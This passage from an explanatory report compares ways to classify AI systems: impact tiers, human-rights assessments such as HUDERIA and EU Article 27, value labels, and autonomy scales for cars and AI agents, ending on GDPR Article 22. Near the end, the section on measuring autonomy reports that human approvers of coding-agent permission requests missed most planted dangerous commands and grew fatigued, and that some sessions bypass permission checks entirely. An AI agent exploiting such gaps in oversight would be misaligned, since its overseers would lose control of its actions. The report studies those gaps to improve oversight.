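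The government's 2024 inventory, the last to use the two older classes, listed more than 1,700 uses of AI when OMB first released it. Agencies had marked 227 of them, roughly one in eight, as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. That share depends partly on how the agencies interpreted the definitions, so it is weak evidence that the rest have little effect on anyone.

### South Korea and Colorado

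The Canadian and American rules bind government bodies, while South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also covers private companies. Under the Act, an AI system is high-impact if it may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights *and* operates in an area the law names, such as energy, drinking water, health care, transport, hiring or lending. Software that orders new bandages for a hospital would therefore not qualify merely because it is used in health care.

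Companies must check for themselves whether a system is high-impact, but they can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer before they invest in compliance. Because asking is voluntary, companies that prefer not to know have little reason to do it. Operators of high-impact systems need a risk management plan, human supervision, measures to protect users and, as far as technically possible, explanations of the results. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year after the duties took effect.

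Colorado's law, which the governor signed in May 2024, uses the term "high-risk" for a test that is really about impact. An AI system is high-risk if it makes a *consequential decision* or is a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets one of eight things:

- education
- employment
- financial services
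- essential government services
- health care
- housing
- insurance
- legal services

The 2024 text of Colorado's law would require developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and most deployers to carry out regular impact assessments. In August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Because the law was still being renegotiated then, its original wording is more useful as an example of an impact test than as a guide to what companies must do today.

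These schemes require different amounts of influence over the decision before they cover a system:

| Scheme | Influence required |
|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Any contribution to an administrative decision that assists or replaces judgement |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for the decision or action |
| Colorado's 2024 text | The output assists the decision and could change its outcome |
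| South Korea's act | No separate threshold in the definition; use in a named area with a possible significant effect |

These rules could treat a tool that summarises a disabled person's file for a caseworker differently. Canada would assess the tool. An American agency could plausibly conclude that the file, not the summary, is the principal basis for the decision. Under Colorado's original wording, coverage would depend on whether the summary could change the outcome, which it could if it left out a doctor's letter.

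None of the three legal definitions includes an error rate, so accuracy does not affect a system's class here either. Under Colorado's original text, accuracy matters only later, when, for example, a lender has to show that it took reasonable care.

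## Classification by effects on human rights and values

The Canadian, American and Korean rules start from a decision or a sector and assess how badly a system could affect someone there. Other methods start from things people value, such as privacy, a fair trial or free elections, and assess a system's effects on each. These methods can cover effects that do not come from any single decision. For example, software that personalises the news for a whole country may influence how people vote, even though it doesn't refuse anyone a benefit or a job.

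### The HUDERIA method

The main official example is the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a guide to assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Governments and companies can use all or part of the guide. The guide accompanies an international treaty on AI but has no legal force, and countries that join the treaty may use a different method.

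HUDERIA has four elements, normally in this order:

1. *Context-based risk analysis*: a team describes the system, looks for conditions that make harm more likely, maps the possible effects and decides how much further work the system needs.
2. *Stakeholder engagement*: the team asks the people who may be affected.
3. *Risk and impact assessment*: the team examines how each harm could come about and grades it in more detail.
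4. *Mitigation plan*: the team decides what to do about each harm and how people can get a remedy.

The team then repeats the review for as long as the system is in use, because its effects can change when the law, the data or the population changes.

One of the guide's examples is a chatbot that a local organisation with 60 employees uses to tell survivors of domestic violence about their legal rights and shelters. In the first element, the team would record the chatbot's purpose, its data, the people it may affect and the degree of human intervention, so autonomy is one fact among many. The team would then look for risk factors in the setting, the design and the way staff use the chatbot. Risk factors, such as an out-of-date list of shelters or a lack of staff training, need not cause harm themselves.

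HUDERIA grades each possible harm by four variables. The last column applies them to a wrong answer about a shelter:

| Variable | What the team estimates | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How serious the harm would be | Very serious, if a survivor has to return to a violent partner |
| Scope | How many people it affects, which groups, and for how long | Few people, but nearly all of them vulnerable |
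| Reversibility | How far people can get back to their earlier situation, and with how much effort | Very low, if someone is injured |
| Probability | How likely the harm is | Depends on how often the list is wrong and whether staff check the answers |

The first three variables make up severity. The team grades each harm separately for each affected group, since the same mistake can hurt some people more than others. If a benefit payment arrives a month late, someone with savings may only be inconvenienced, while someone without savings may lose their flat. Scope also includes *exposure*, the share of a group that suffers the harm. Software that allocates public benefits may affect a small part of the population but most of its poorest members.

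The guide lets authorities or project teams choose how to combine the grades, using a calculation, a risk matrix or a set of rules. For human rights, the Council of Europe suggests that the method take account of grave harm to a few people as well as slight harm to many, so the chatbot could rank above a system with millions of users. For democracy and the rule of law, it suggests looking at widespread, long-lasting effects.

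HUDERIA also has no fixed tiers. After the first element, the team may conclude that the effects are insignificant or unlikely and stop, or it may decide that the system is incompatible with human rights and should not be built. Otherwise it continues, with as much effort as the risks seem to justify. This flexibility lets a small charity use the method, but two teams could follow the guide with the same facts and reach different conclusions.

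HUDERIA also includes "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all. These cover whether existing ways of solving the problem would work better, whether the available data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the staff and money to control the risks. The charity might find that a telephone line staffed by trained people would solve the problem with less danger.

If the charity goes ahead, the mitigation plan ranks avoiding the harm first, then reducing it, then restoring people's earlier situation, and last compensating them. The chatbot could avoid one harm by passing every question about shelters to staff, whereas a daily check of the list would only reduce it.

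### The assessment in Article 27

The EU AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* sets out who they are:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, if they use a high-risk system from the Act's list in any area except critical infrastructure
- any deployer that uses a high-risk system for credit scoring, or for assessing risks and setting prices in life and health insurance

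Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, a city council that ranks job applicants with AI needs a fundamental rights impact assessment, while a supermarket chain that uses the same software does not, even though the applicants have the same interests at stake. Article 27 does not cover high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, unless it also has a use listed in Annex III.

The deployer must finish the assessment before it first uses the system, though in similar cases it can rely on an earlier one, including one by the provider. The assessment has to cover six things:

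- how the system fits into the deployer's work
- how long and how often the deployer will use it
- which people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how human oversight will work
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the Act, and updates them if the facts change. This duty, like the others for listed high-risk systems, applies from 2 December 2027.

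This assessment comes after classification, whereas HUDERIA's first element helps decide how much attention a system needs. The system is already high-risk when the deployer starts the assessment and stays high-risk whatever the deployer finds. Even if the council finds almost no danger to applicants, its other duties remain. If a company uses an unlisted system that gravely affects people's rights, Article 27 does not require it to look for those effects. The article also sets no level of harm at which a deployer must give up its plans, and the six items an assessment must cover do not include whether AI is the right tool.

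Much will depend on the questionnaire that the EU's AI Office must develop, because deployers must submit a completed copy. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, called for meaningful public consultation on it. The July 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, require the questionnaire to let deployers refer to their data protection assessment or copy relevant parts of it, which saves duplicate work. However, that assessment may include little about, for instance, how a rejected applicant can complain, and a hurried deployer may copy from it and add too little.

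Many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically, according to *Assessing high-risk AI* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the assessment into five phases and is mainly for public authorities.

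### From values to observables

Neither HUDERIA nor Article 27 specifies exactly what an assessor should examine to determine whether a system respects a value. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) tries to fill this gap with four linked levels. A *value* is a general concern that should guide people's actions. A *criterion* defines when a system fulfils or violates the value. An *indicator* shows whether the system meets the criterion, and an *observable* is what the assessor finds.

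For transparency, one branch of the chain looks like this:

- **Value:** transparency
- **Criterion:** disclosure of where the data came from
- **Indicator:** whether someone has documented the data's origin
- **Observable:** a complete log of all training and operating data with version control (best), a log kept by an intermediary such as the data supplier (middle), or no log at all (worst)

An assessor can ask to see a log, which is easier to check than "transparency", a term people can disagree about. But a log covers only a small part of transparency, and even a perfect one would not help a rejected applicant who wants to know what went wrong. The group lists twelve indicators for transparency, including whether the model is simple enough to follow and whether the people affected can understand the explanations.

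The chain also doesn't remove value judgements. The group emphasises that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones, so people have to argue for their choices at every step. In an example it borrows, everyone may want a lake to have good water quality, but people who drink the water want a low phosphate level, while people who fish there want a higher one because phosphate feeds the fish. Measuring the phosphate exactly doesn't settle which level is good.

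The group then condenses the results into a label modelled on the energy label for household appliances. The label has separate grades for transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The group suggests five to seven levels for each, for example A to G.

A grade for one value still has to combine many indicators. The group prefers minimum requirements, under which a system needs a certain result on every indicator to earn a given grade, because an average would let a good result make up for a bad one. For example, checking a system for bias is useless if the developer then does nothing about the bias, so the check alone should not earn a better grade. However, a developer gains nothing by improving one indicator while another holds the grade down, so the group suggests adding a plus sign for systems that exceed the minimum on some indicators.

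*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), a later specification written for the German engineering association VDE, returns partly to averages. It scores an A as 0 and a G as 6, averages the indicators under each criterion and rounds the result to a grade. Some indicators are "negative anchors", and a G on any of these gives the whole criterion a G. The criteria under each value are also averaged, but without anchors.

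The difference matters. Transparency has four criteria in the specification. Suppose a system fails a negative anchor under one of them and does perfectly on the other three:

(6 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.5, which rounds to 2, a C

A buyer who sees a C for transparency would be unlikely to guess that the system completely failed one of the four criteria, because the strict minimum applies to each criterion but not to the overall transparency grade.

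Both versions of the label describe the system regardless of where it is used. A system that decides who gets a kidney can still do harm even if it earns an A for privacy. To assess the stakes, the 2020 report uses the matrix of harm and dependence adapted from Krafft and Zweig, and it suggests that regulators require minimum grades for more dangerous uses. Hauschke and Hildebrandt also set no minimum grade but allow companies and governments to do so.

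### Well-being indicators

IEEE 7010, a recommended practice from 2020, is based on human well-being rather than rights. Its users choose indicators from areas such as health, work, community, the environment and satisfaction with life, collect data on them, use the results to improve the system, and then repeat the process. A hospital that introduces software to plan nurses' shifts could survey the nurses about their sleep, stress and family life before the change and six months after it.

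Benefits count as well as harms, so a system can be classified as good for people rather than merely safe. HUDERIA also records positive effects, partly because a system can distribute its benefits unfairly. But well-being data are poorly suited to classifying systems before release, since the most useful measurements come from people the system already affects. Changes in well-being can also have other causes. If nurses sleep better after a hospital adopts new software, the hospital has to work out whether the software is responsible or whether they sleep better because it hired more staff.

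An AI system can improve average well-being while violating some people's rights. If a hospital's scheduling software gives most nurses better hours by assigning every unpopular night shift to the few who are pregnant, average satisfaction may rise even though the hospital is discriminating against the pregnant nurses.

### Weighing values against each other

Any scheme that turns effects on several values into one tier has to decide how much each value counts. Lost income can be compared in euros, but privacy and equal treatment have no common unit. Mökander and colleagues note that apparent agreement on ethical principles can hide tensions between those principles, some of which have no fixed solution.

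Suppose a regulator rates two AI systems from 0 to 10 on harm to privacy and on harm to equal treatment, and puts a system in the top tier if the weighted average of its two ratings is at least 5.

| System | Privacy | Equal treatment | Average with equal weights | Average with 30% privacy, 70% equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection that reads benefit claimants' bank records | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
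| School admissions software that favours some postcodes | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

When privacy and equal treatment have equal weight, only the fraud detection software is in the top tier, but if equal treatment counts for 70%, the admissions software replaces it. The order reverses when the weight on privacy falls below about 45%, so a slight preference for equal treatment is enough to change it. A reader who sees only the final tier cannot tell that it depended on this choice of weights. The points that Canada's questionnaire assigns to each answer also act as weights.

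Separate grades avoid the problem unless someone needs a single answer. A label that showed a poor privacy grade for the fraud software and a poor justice grade for the admissions software would give a buyer more information than either average. A regulator could also attach duties to each grade, requiring stronger limits on data for the fraud software and a discrimination test for the admissions software. But a regulator with only one inspector must choose which system to inspect first, and to do so it must again decide how much weight to give privacy and justice.

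Minimum thresholds prevent a good result on one value from offsetting a severe harm to another. If a score of 7 or more for either harm put a system in the top tier, both systems would be in that tier regardless of the weights. Thresholds are the best protection against this effect of averaging, but someone still has to set one for each value. They would also miss a system that scores 6 for both harms, even though its average under equal weights is higher than that of the other two. A scheme could catch that system by combining thresholds with an average, but it would then need weights again.

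The AI Ethics Impact Group would have regulators rank the values for each area of use, for example by negotiating with everyone affected, and let users apply stricter preferences of their own. As a rule of thumb when values conflict, it suggests asking which choice keeps more options open. A hospital could apply this when a more accurate diagnostic tool needs patients' full records. The rule would favor a less accurate tool that needs less data, because the hospital could improve the tool later but could not undo a leak of the records.

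HUDERIA goes into more detail about whom to ask, with special attention to people who face more risk than others, are particularly vulnerable or have little influence over the system. Members of the assessment team should also consider how their own education, income and position limit what they notice. A team of well-paid engineers may not think of a claimant who shares a phone with three relatives and misses the message about an appeal.

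Neither HUDERIA nor the AI Act requires the participation of affected people. HUDERIA leaves the decision to the authorities or the project team, and Recital 96 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says only that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups. Participation would not produce a common unit for weighing rights either. Benefit claimants would probably give privacy more weight and parents outside the favoured postcodes less, each with good reason. But those affected would at least know about the choice and have a chance to object.

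### Rights as quantities of risk

Lawyers also disagree about whether an assessor can grade harm to a right at all. This question affects the technical standards that support the AI Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft risk management standard prEN 18228 covers risks to health and safety together with those to fundamental rights. An engineer could then record a faulty brake and an unfair refusal of asylum in the same kind of table.

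The argument against rating systems by their expected number of rights violations is that a right is a claim others must respect, and a person does not lose it because violations are rare. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. An expected number of violations is not evidence that a limit meets any of these conditions. A court does not dismiss an asylum seeker's complaint about a software system because the system handled 10,000 other cases correctly. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions, so no benefit can outweigh a violation.

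Defenders of grading can reply that an assessment has to deal in likelihoods because it takes place before any violation has occurred. A ministry with 200 AI systems and three lawyers needs some way to decide which to examine first, and the severity and probability of harm are better guides than order of arrival. HUDERIA's idea of severity follows the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, among other sources, and was not taken from engineering. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, also treats the assessment as open to method and sets out key elements for a model template. Judges consider how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate, so degrees of harm are already part of rights law.

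The two sides are partly answering different questions. A ministry can use severity and probability to decide which system to examine first, but not to determine whether a system is lawful. A sensible assessment would therefore settle legality separately and use the grades only to set priorities among the remaining problems. HUDERIA comes close to this, since teams are expected to take legal obligations into account when they plan mitigation and may reject a system as incompatible with human rights. But at the same stage they also consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and HUDERIA does not make clear which test comes first.

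A careless team using a risk matrix could treat a rights violation as acceptable because it is unlikely. Suppose police use face recognition at a railway station and wrongly detain one traveller in 100,000. The probability would look very low on the matrix, but the police would still need a legal ground for detaining that traveller, and a low error rate does not provide one.

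## Scales of autonomy

Autonomy scales rank a system by how work is divided between it and the people around it, whereas impact questionnaires and human rights assessments cover how a system could affect people. Levels of autonomy differ mainly in who plans the task, who carries it out, who approves the steps and who takes over when something goes wrong.

Suppose a company uses software to pay its invoices. The software decides which invoices to pay first and makes the transfers, and an accountant approves each transfer. If the software later needs approval only for transfers above €10,000, it becomes more autonomous, although it does the same work with the same skill.

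### From undersea robots to cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known early scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater robots. The scale's ten levels describe the options open to a designer. At level 1 the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer performs the whole task alone, which was not yet possible in undersea work at the time.

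Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) use a condensed version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 2, the computer offers the human a full set of options. At level 5, it carries out its own suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. The list separates several kinds of approval but does not cover who takes over if the computer fails.

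That question is central to the driving levels of SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), also known as J3016, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The division of work changes most between levels 2 and 4:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
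|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | Car | Car | Car |
| Watching the road | Driver, at all times | Car | Car |
| Taking over when the system cannot continue | Driver, possibly without warning | A person, when the car requests it | Car |

In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind the standard, explains how the levels differ. At level 2, the driver must be ready to react if something falls off the truck ahead. At level 3, the person in the driver's seat can do something else until the car requests a takeover. Because that person can't take over in a split second, the car has to manage any emergency first. A level 4 car must always be able to bring itself to safety. A car that can usually pull onto the shoulder, but would need a person's help on a bridge with no shoulder, is still level 3.

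A passenger might not notice the difference between level 3 and level 4. Suppose a driverless car is stuck behind a double-parked van. Wendling classes the car as level 3 if someone in a control centre steers it around the van with a joystick, and as level 4 if that person only sends instructions and the car does the driving.

SAE assigns levels by the role that a system's design gives to people, regardless of what they do. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. Engineers can therefore determine the level before anyone drives the car, but the level doesn't show whether drivers pay attention. A counterweight on the steering wheel could defeat Tesla's early check for the driver's hands, and some drivers left their seats.

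### Five roles for the user of an agent

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. They illustrate all five with the same request, to find out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the research and does most of it. When the user opens a search engine, the agent may suggest search terms, and on request it summarises a report. It does not act on its own suggestions without approval.
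2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits directly, and they divide the work. The agent might read and summarise reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data. If the agent meets a paywall, the user decides whether to get the article. The user can change the agent's work or take it over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks the user which areas to explore further and checks its references with them. The user can pause the agent and request changes, though there may be no way to edit the results or take over.
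4. **Approver.** The agent displays its plan for information only and chooses the data itself. It contacts the user only when it gets stuck, for example at a login screen, or before a consequential step. Before writing the report it proposes a bullet-point format and waits for a yes or no. An agent at the consultant level might instead ask what the user wants from the report.
5. **Observer.** The agent does everything up to the finished report and finds its own way around obstacles. The user can read a log of its activity and switch it off, but cannot give it any input.

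Feng and colleagues classified products as of June 2025, placing Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. Level 1 suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions, so they don't treat a higher level as better. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that it could be justified in a closed simulation or where the material is so complex that a human would only add errors.

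### Autonomy, capability and agency

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from an agent's capability and environment. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on simple tasks.

Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, give this claim some support. Anthropic measured how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these stretches last less than about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth, whereas one would expect a jump at each new model release if capability alone determined autonomy. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised.

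An agent's autonomy is only partly separate from its capability. A developer can always lower a capable agent's autonomy by making it ask for permission, but an agent that fails at most research requests will need help however the developer designs it. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is useful.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, the capacity to form an intention, in a broad sense, and act on it. An agent's agency depends heavily on its tools. One that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. Another agent may have dozens of tools and still ask its user for feedback before it acts.

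Developers can make an agent safer by reducing its agency or its autonomy. Removing its payment tool reduces its agency, while requiring approval for each payment reduces its autonomy. Removing the tool is more dependable, because approval works only if someone reads the requests, but an agent without the tool can't pay for anything.

Feng and colleagues suggest using their levels in *autonomy certificates*. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A government institute, a non-profit such as METR or a company could issue it. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the tools or the environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

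Certificates could help developers combine agents. A group of only level 1 agents would stall because every agent would be waiting for instructions, and a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it. Feng and colleagues think certificates could also be useful in companies' safety tests, some of which check whether an agent can complete a dangerous task unaided. A level 4 agent might fail such a test only because it stops for approval. If a user would simply approve, the agent is about as dangerous as a level 5 agent that completes the task.

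A certificate would not show how much harm an agent could do. The calculator agent might need a level 5 certificate and be harmless, while a level 2 agent could help a user attack a power grid. Renewal could also be hard to enforce when users can add tools themselves, because the developer might not know the certificate no longer applied.

### Liability and control

Autonomy scales are probably most useful for assigning responsibility, because it makes little sense to blame people for what they could not control. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes five levels for this purpose, based on how broad an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and how freely it can use outside systems. As the user's control falls, liability shifts towards the developers, including the makers of the underlying model and of the software around it.

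The brief deals with tort law, which lets injured people claim compensation even if they have no contract with whoever harmed them. They usually have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Suppose an agent drafts an order for 500 printers instead of 5, and an office manager sends it without looking. The manager was in control and would bear most of the responsibility. If the agent instead places the order overnight without asking anyone, the developer would bear more of the responsibility.

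Interface is inconsistent about where responsibility begins to shift away from users. Its summary says the shift starts at levels 3 and 4, but its main text says users remain mostly responsible up to level 3 and the shift comes at levels 4 and 5. A court would need a clearer answer for a level 3 agent. For level 5, Interface suggests that strict liability might be appropriate, so an injured person would not have to prove carelessness.

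Interface bases its proposal on the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which it describes as using levels of autonomy. The sections that set out the Act's scheme instead use a single threshold, the self-driving test. A car passes if one of its features can drive it safely and legally without anyone controlling it or monitoring it to intervene immediately. The government then authorises each feature for one of two modes. In "user-in-charge" mode, someone in the car is in a position to take control. In "no-user-in-charge" mode, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

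Under Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence if the car runs a red light while driving itself. This immunity has four main exceptions:

- The car has told the user to take control, and the time allowed for doing so has run out.
- The user walks away from a car that is illegally parked.
- The car enters a toll road and nobody pays.
- The user knows that someone has tampered with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to, or has done the tampering.

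In other respects the user counts as the driver, so rules about a driver's condition or qualifications still apply. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", has general responsibility for making sure the car still passes the self-driving test. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the government can suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* supports Interface's principle that liability should follow control, but it is a weaker precedent for a five-step scale. It also concerns criminal liability, while a 2018 law covers civil claims, which are closer to Interface's subject. British users can rely on an official check before a car drives itself, and Interface acknowledges that no such check exists for AI agents. Parts of the Act are not yet in force, so there is little evidence of how well it works even for cars.

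If less control always meant less liability, users might carelessly deploy the most autonomous agents available because someone else would pay for the damage. Interface would therefore keep users responsible for choosing and deploying an agent with care, and developers responsible for building in safeguards and opportunities for oversight.

Interface also expects stricter standards for level 5 to encourage developers to build agents with real control points, such as approval for payments. But if a user's approval shifts liability to the user, a developer can protect itself by adding a confirmation box to every step, whether or not users read the boxes. The proposal therefore depends on measuring how much control users really have.

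### How to measure autonomy

One method is to read the code that runs an agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers rated each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes:

- the actions the agent can take
- the environment it can reach
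- how freely its component agents interact
- how often it consults a human
- how well people can see what it is doing

A single setting can determine much of an application's autonomy rating. AutoGen's human-input setting makes an agent consult a person at every step, only about when to stop, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating for human involvement. Most developers kept the framework's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults strongly influences how autonomous the finished agents are.

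The raters' overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that do not appear in the framework's own settings.

Reading an agent's code is inexpensive and safe, and it can be done before release, but it misses much of how the agent and its user interact. An application may have one agent that talks to the user while several others work without human input. Cihon and colleagues also treat an agent's range of actions as part of its autonomy, whereas Feng and colleagues would call this agency. An agent that has many tools but checks every step with its user would get mixed ratings from Cihon and colleagues and a low level from Feng and colleagues.

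Feng and colleagues propose testing agents with a user on standby. The agent first works alone and counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a set threshold. If it falls short, the user helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals and then giving advice. The agent's level depends on the least help it needs to reach the threshold.

This test seems to undermine their separation of autonomy from capability. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and two agents run from start to finish without asking anyone anything. If one completes 85% of its tasks and the other completes 40%, only the first counts as level 5, although the developers of both gave the user the same role.

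According to Anthropic, people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, so counting approvals alone would understate how much they supervise it.

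Anthropic has less information about agents that its customers build on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of these agents' tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as a search or a file edit). This is an upper bound, because Anthropic had Claude classify the calls, and Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, which are harder to check.

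Requiring human approval can also provide very little oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check stopped 89%.

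The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users might be more careful. But the testers' results worsened from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which suggests fatigue. A scale that ranks an agent as less autonomous because a human approves every step would overstate that human's control. Reviewing a plan seems to involve more judgement, even though it happens only once.

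### Levels that change during use

A product's autonomy level can change when its settings do. SAE assigns the level to whichever feature is engaged, so a car can be at level 3 on a motorway and level 0 once the driver takes the wheel at the exit. Claude Code can wait for approval of each action, rely on an automated check or skip permission checks. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

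In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. For anyone who had kept the old default, the agent became more autonomous with no change in the model or the task. The level of autonomy can also fall during a session, because the program goes back to asking the user if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total.

A certifier could rate each product by the most autonomous setting it allows, but then most products with a bypass option would be near the top of the scale. Rating every setting separately, as SAE does with features, would be more informative, but after an accident someone would have to know which setting was on. For cars, the UK Act requires that authorisations make it possible to tell which feature is engaged at any moment. Agents would need reliable logs for the same purpose.

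A single level also summarises several different things. When Claude Code asks the user to approve every action, it still does most of the planning, as a level 3 or 4 agent would, but the user has a control that Feng and colleagues list under level 1. Some researchers therefore prefer to describe agents along several dimensions.

Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether a person or another AI system. In their example, someone asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it on to a specialist agent, which makes the chatbot the specialist's user. If the specialist consults the chatbot at every step, the specialist has a low level of autonomy on their scale, even though no human sees the exchange. The person who asked may not know that the specialist exists, so the low level would be a poor reason to hold that person liable for the specialist's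 mistakes. The low level would presumably also fail to satisfy a law that requires human involvement.

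## Laws that depend on how much a human is involved

Some laws impose certain duties only when software decides alone, or nearly alone. Those duties do not cover decisions in which a human plays a larger part, even if the decisions affect people just as much. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, human involvement does not determine a system's class. But the EU's older data protection law, New York City's hiring law and California's privacy rules all have duties that depend on it, and each sets a different threshold.

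### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online credit application is a standard example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

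Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a bank can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions merely by having a clerk confirm each refusal. The review has to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

A company can also split the work with another company. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

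The Court found that Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. It held that "decision" includes a credit score. Software produced the score without human help, and a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The score was therefore an automated decision by SCHUFA, whatever the bank's staff did afterwards.

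The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If it had counted only the bank's action as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because banks generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates scores. After the judgment, scoring of this kind is illegal unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court that referred the case doubted that German law provided an exception, since the relevant statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

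Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. This makes the test harder to evade on paper, but it also means an agency's duties depend on how its customers behave. If one lender almost always follows a score and another treats it as a minor factor, the same score counts as a decision in the first case and probably not in the second. The agency may not know which kind of lender it is dealing with. The Court also gave no percentage for "almost all", so it is unclear what would happen if a bank overrode the score in a tenth of cases.

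The Court strengthened the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach the result. It also held that an agency claiming trade secrecy must let an authority or court weigh the competing interests.

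The Commission proposed weakening Article 22 in its "Digital Omnibus" amendments to the GDPR. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the amendments would have stopped treating the article as a prohibition with limited exceptions. *The Digital Omnibus* reports that this change no longer appeared in a draft compromise among the member states in early 2026. Parliament and Council must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

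### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers employers in New York City that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

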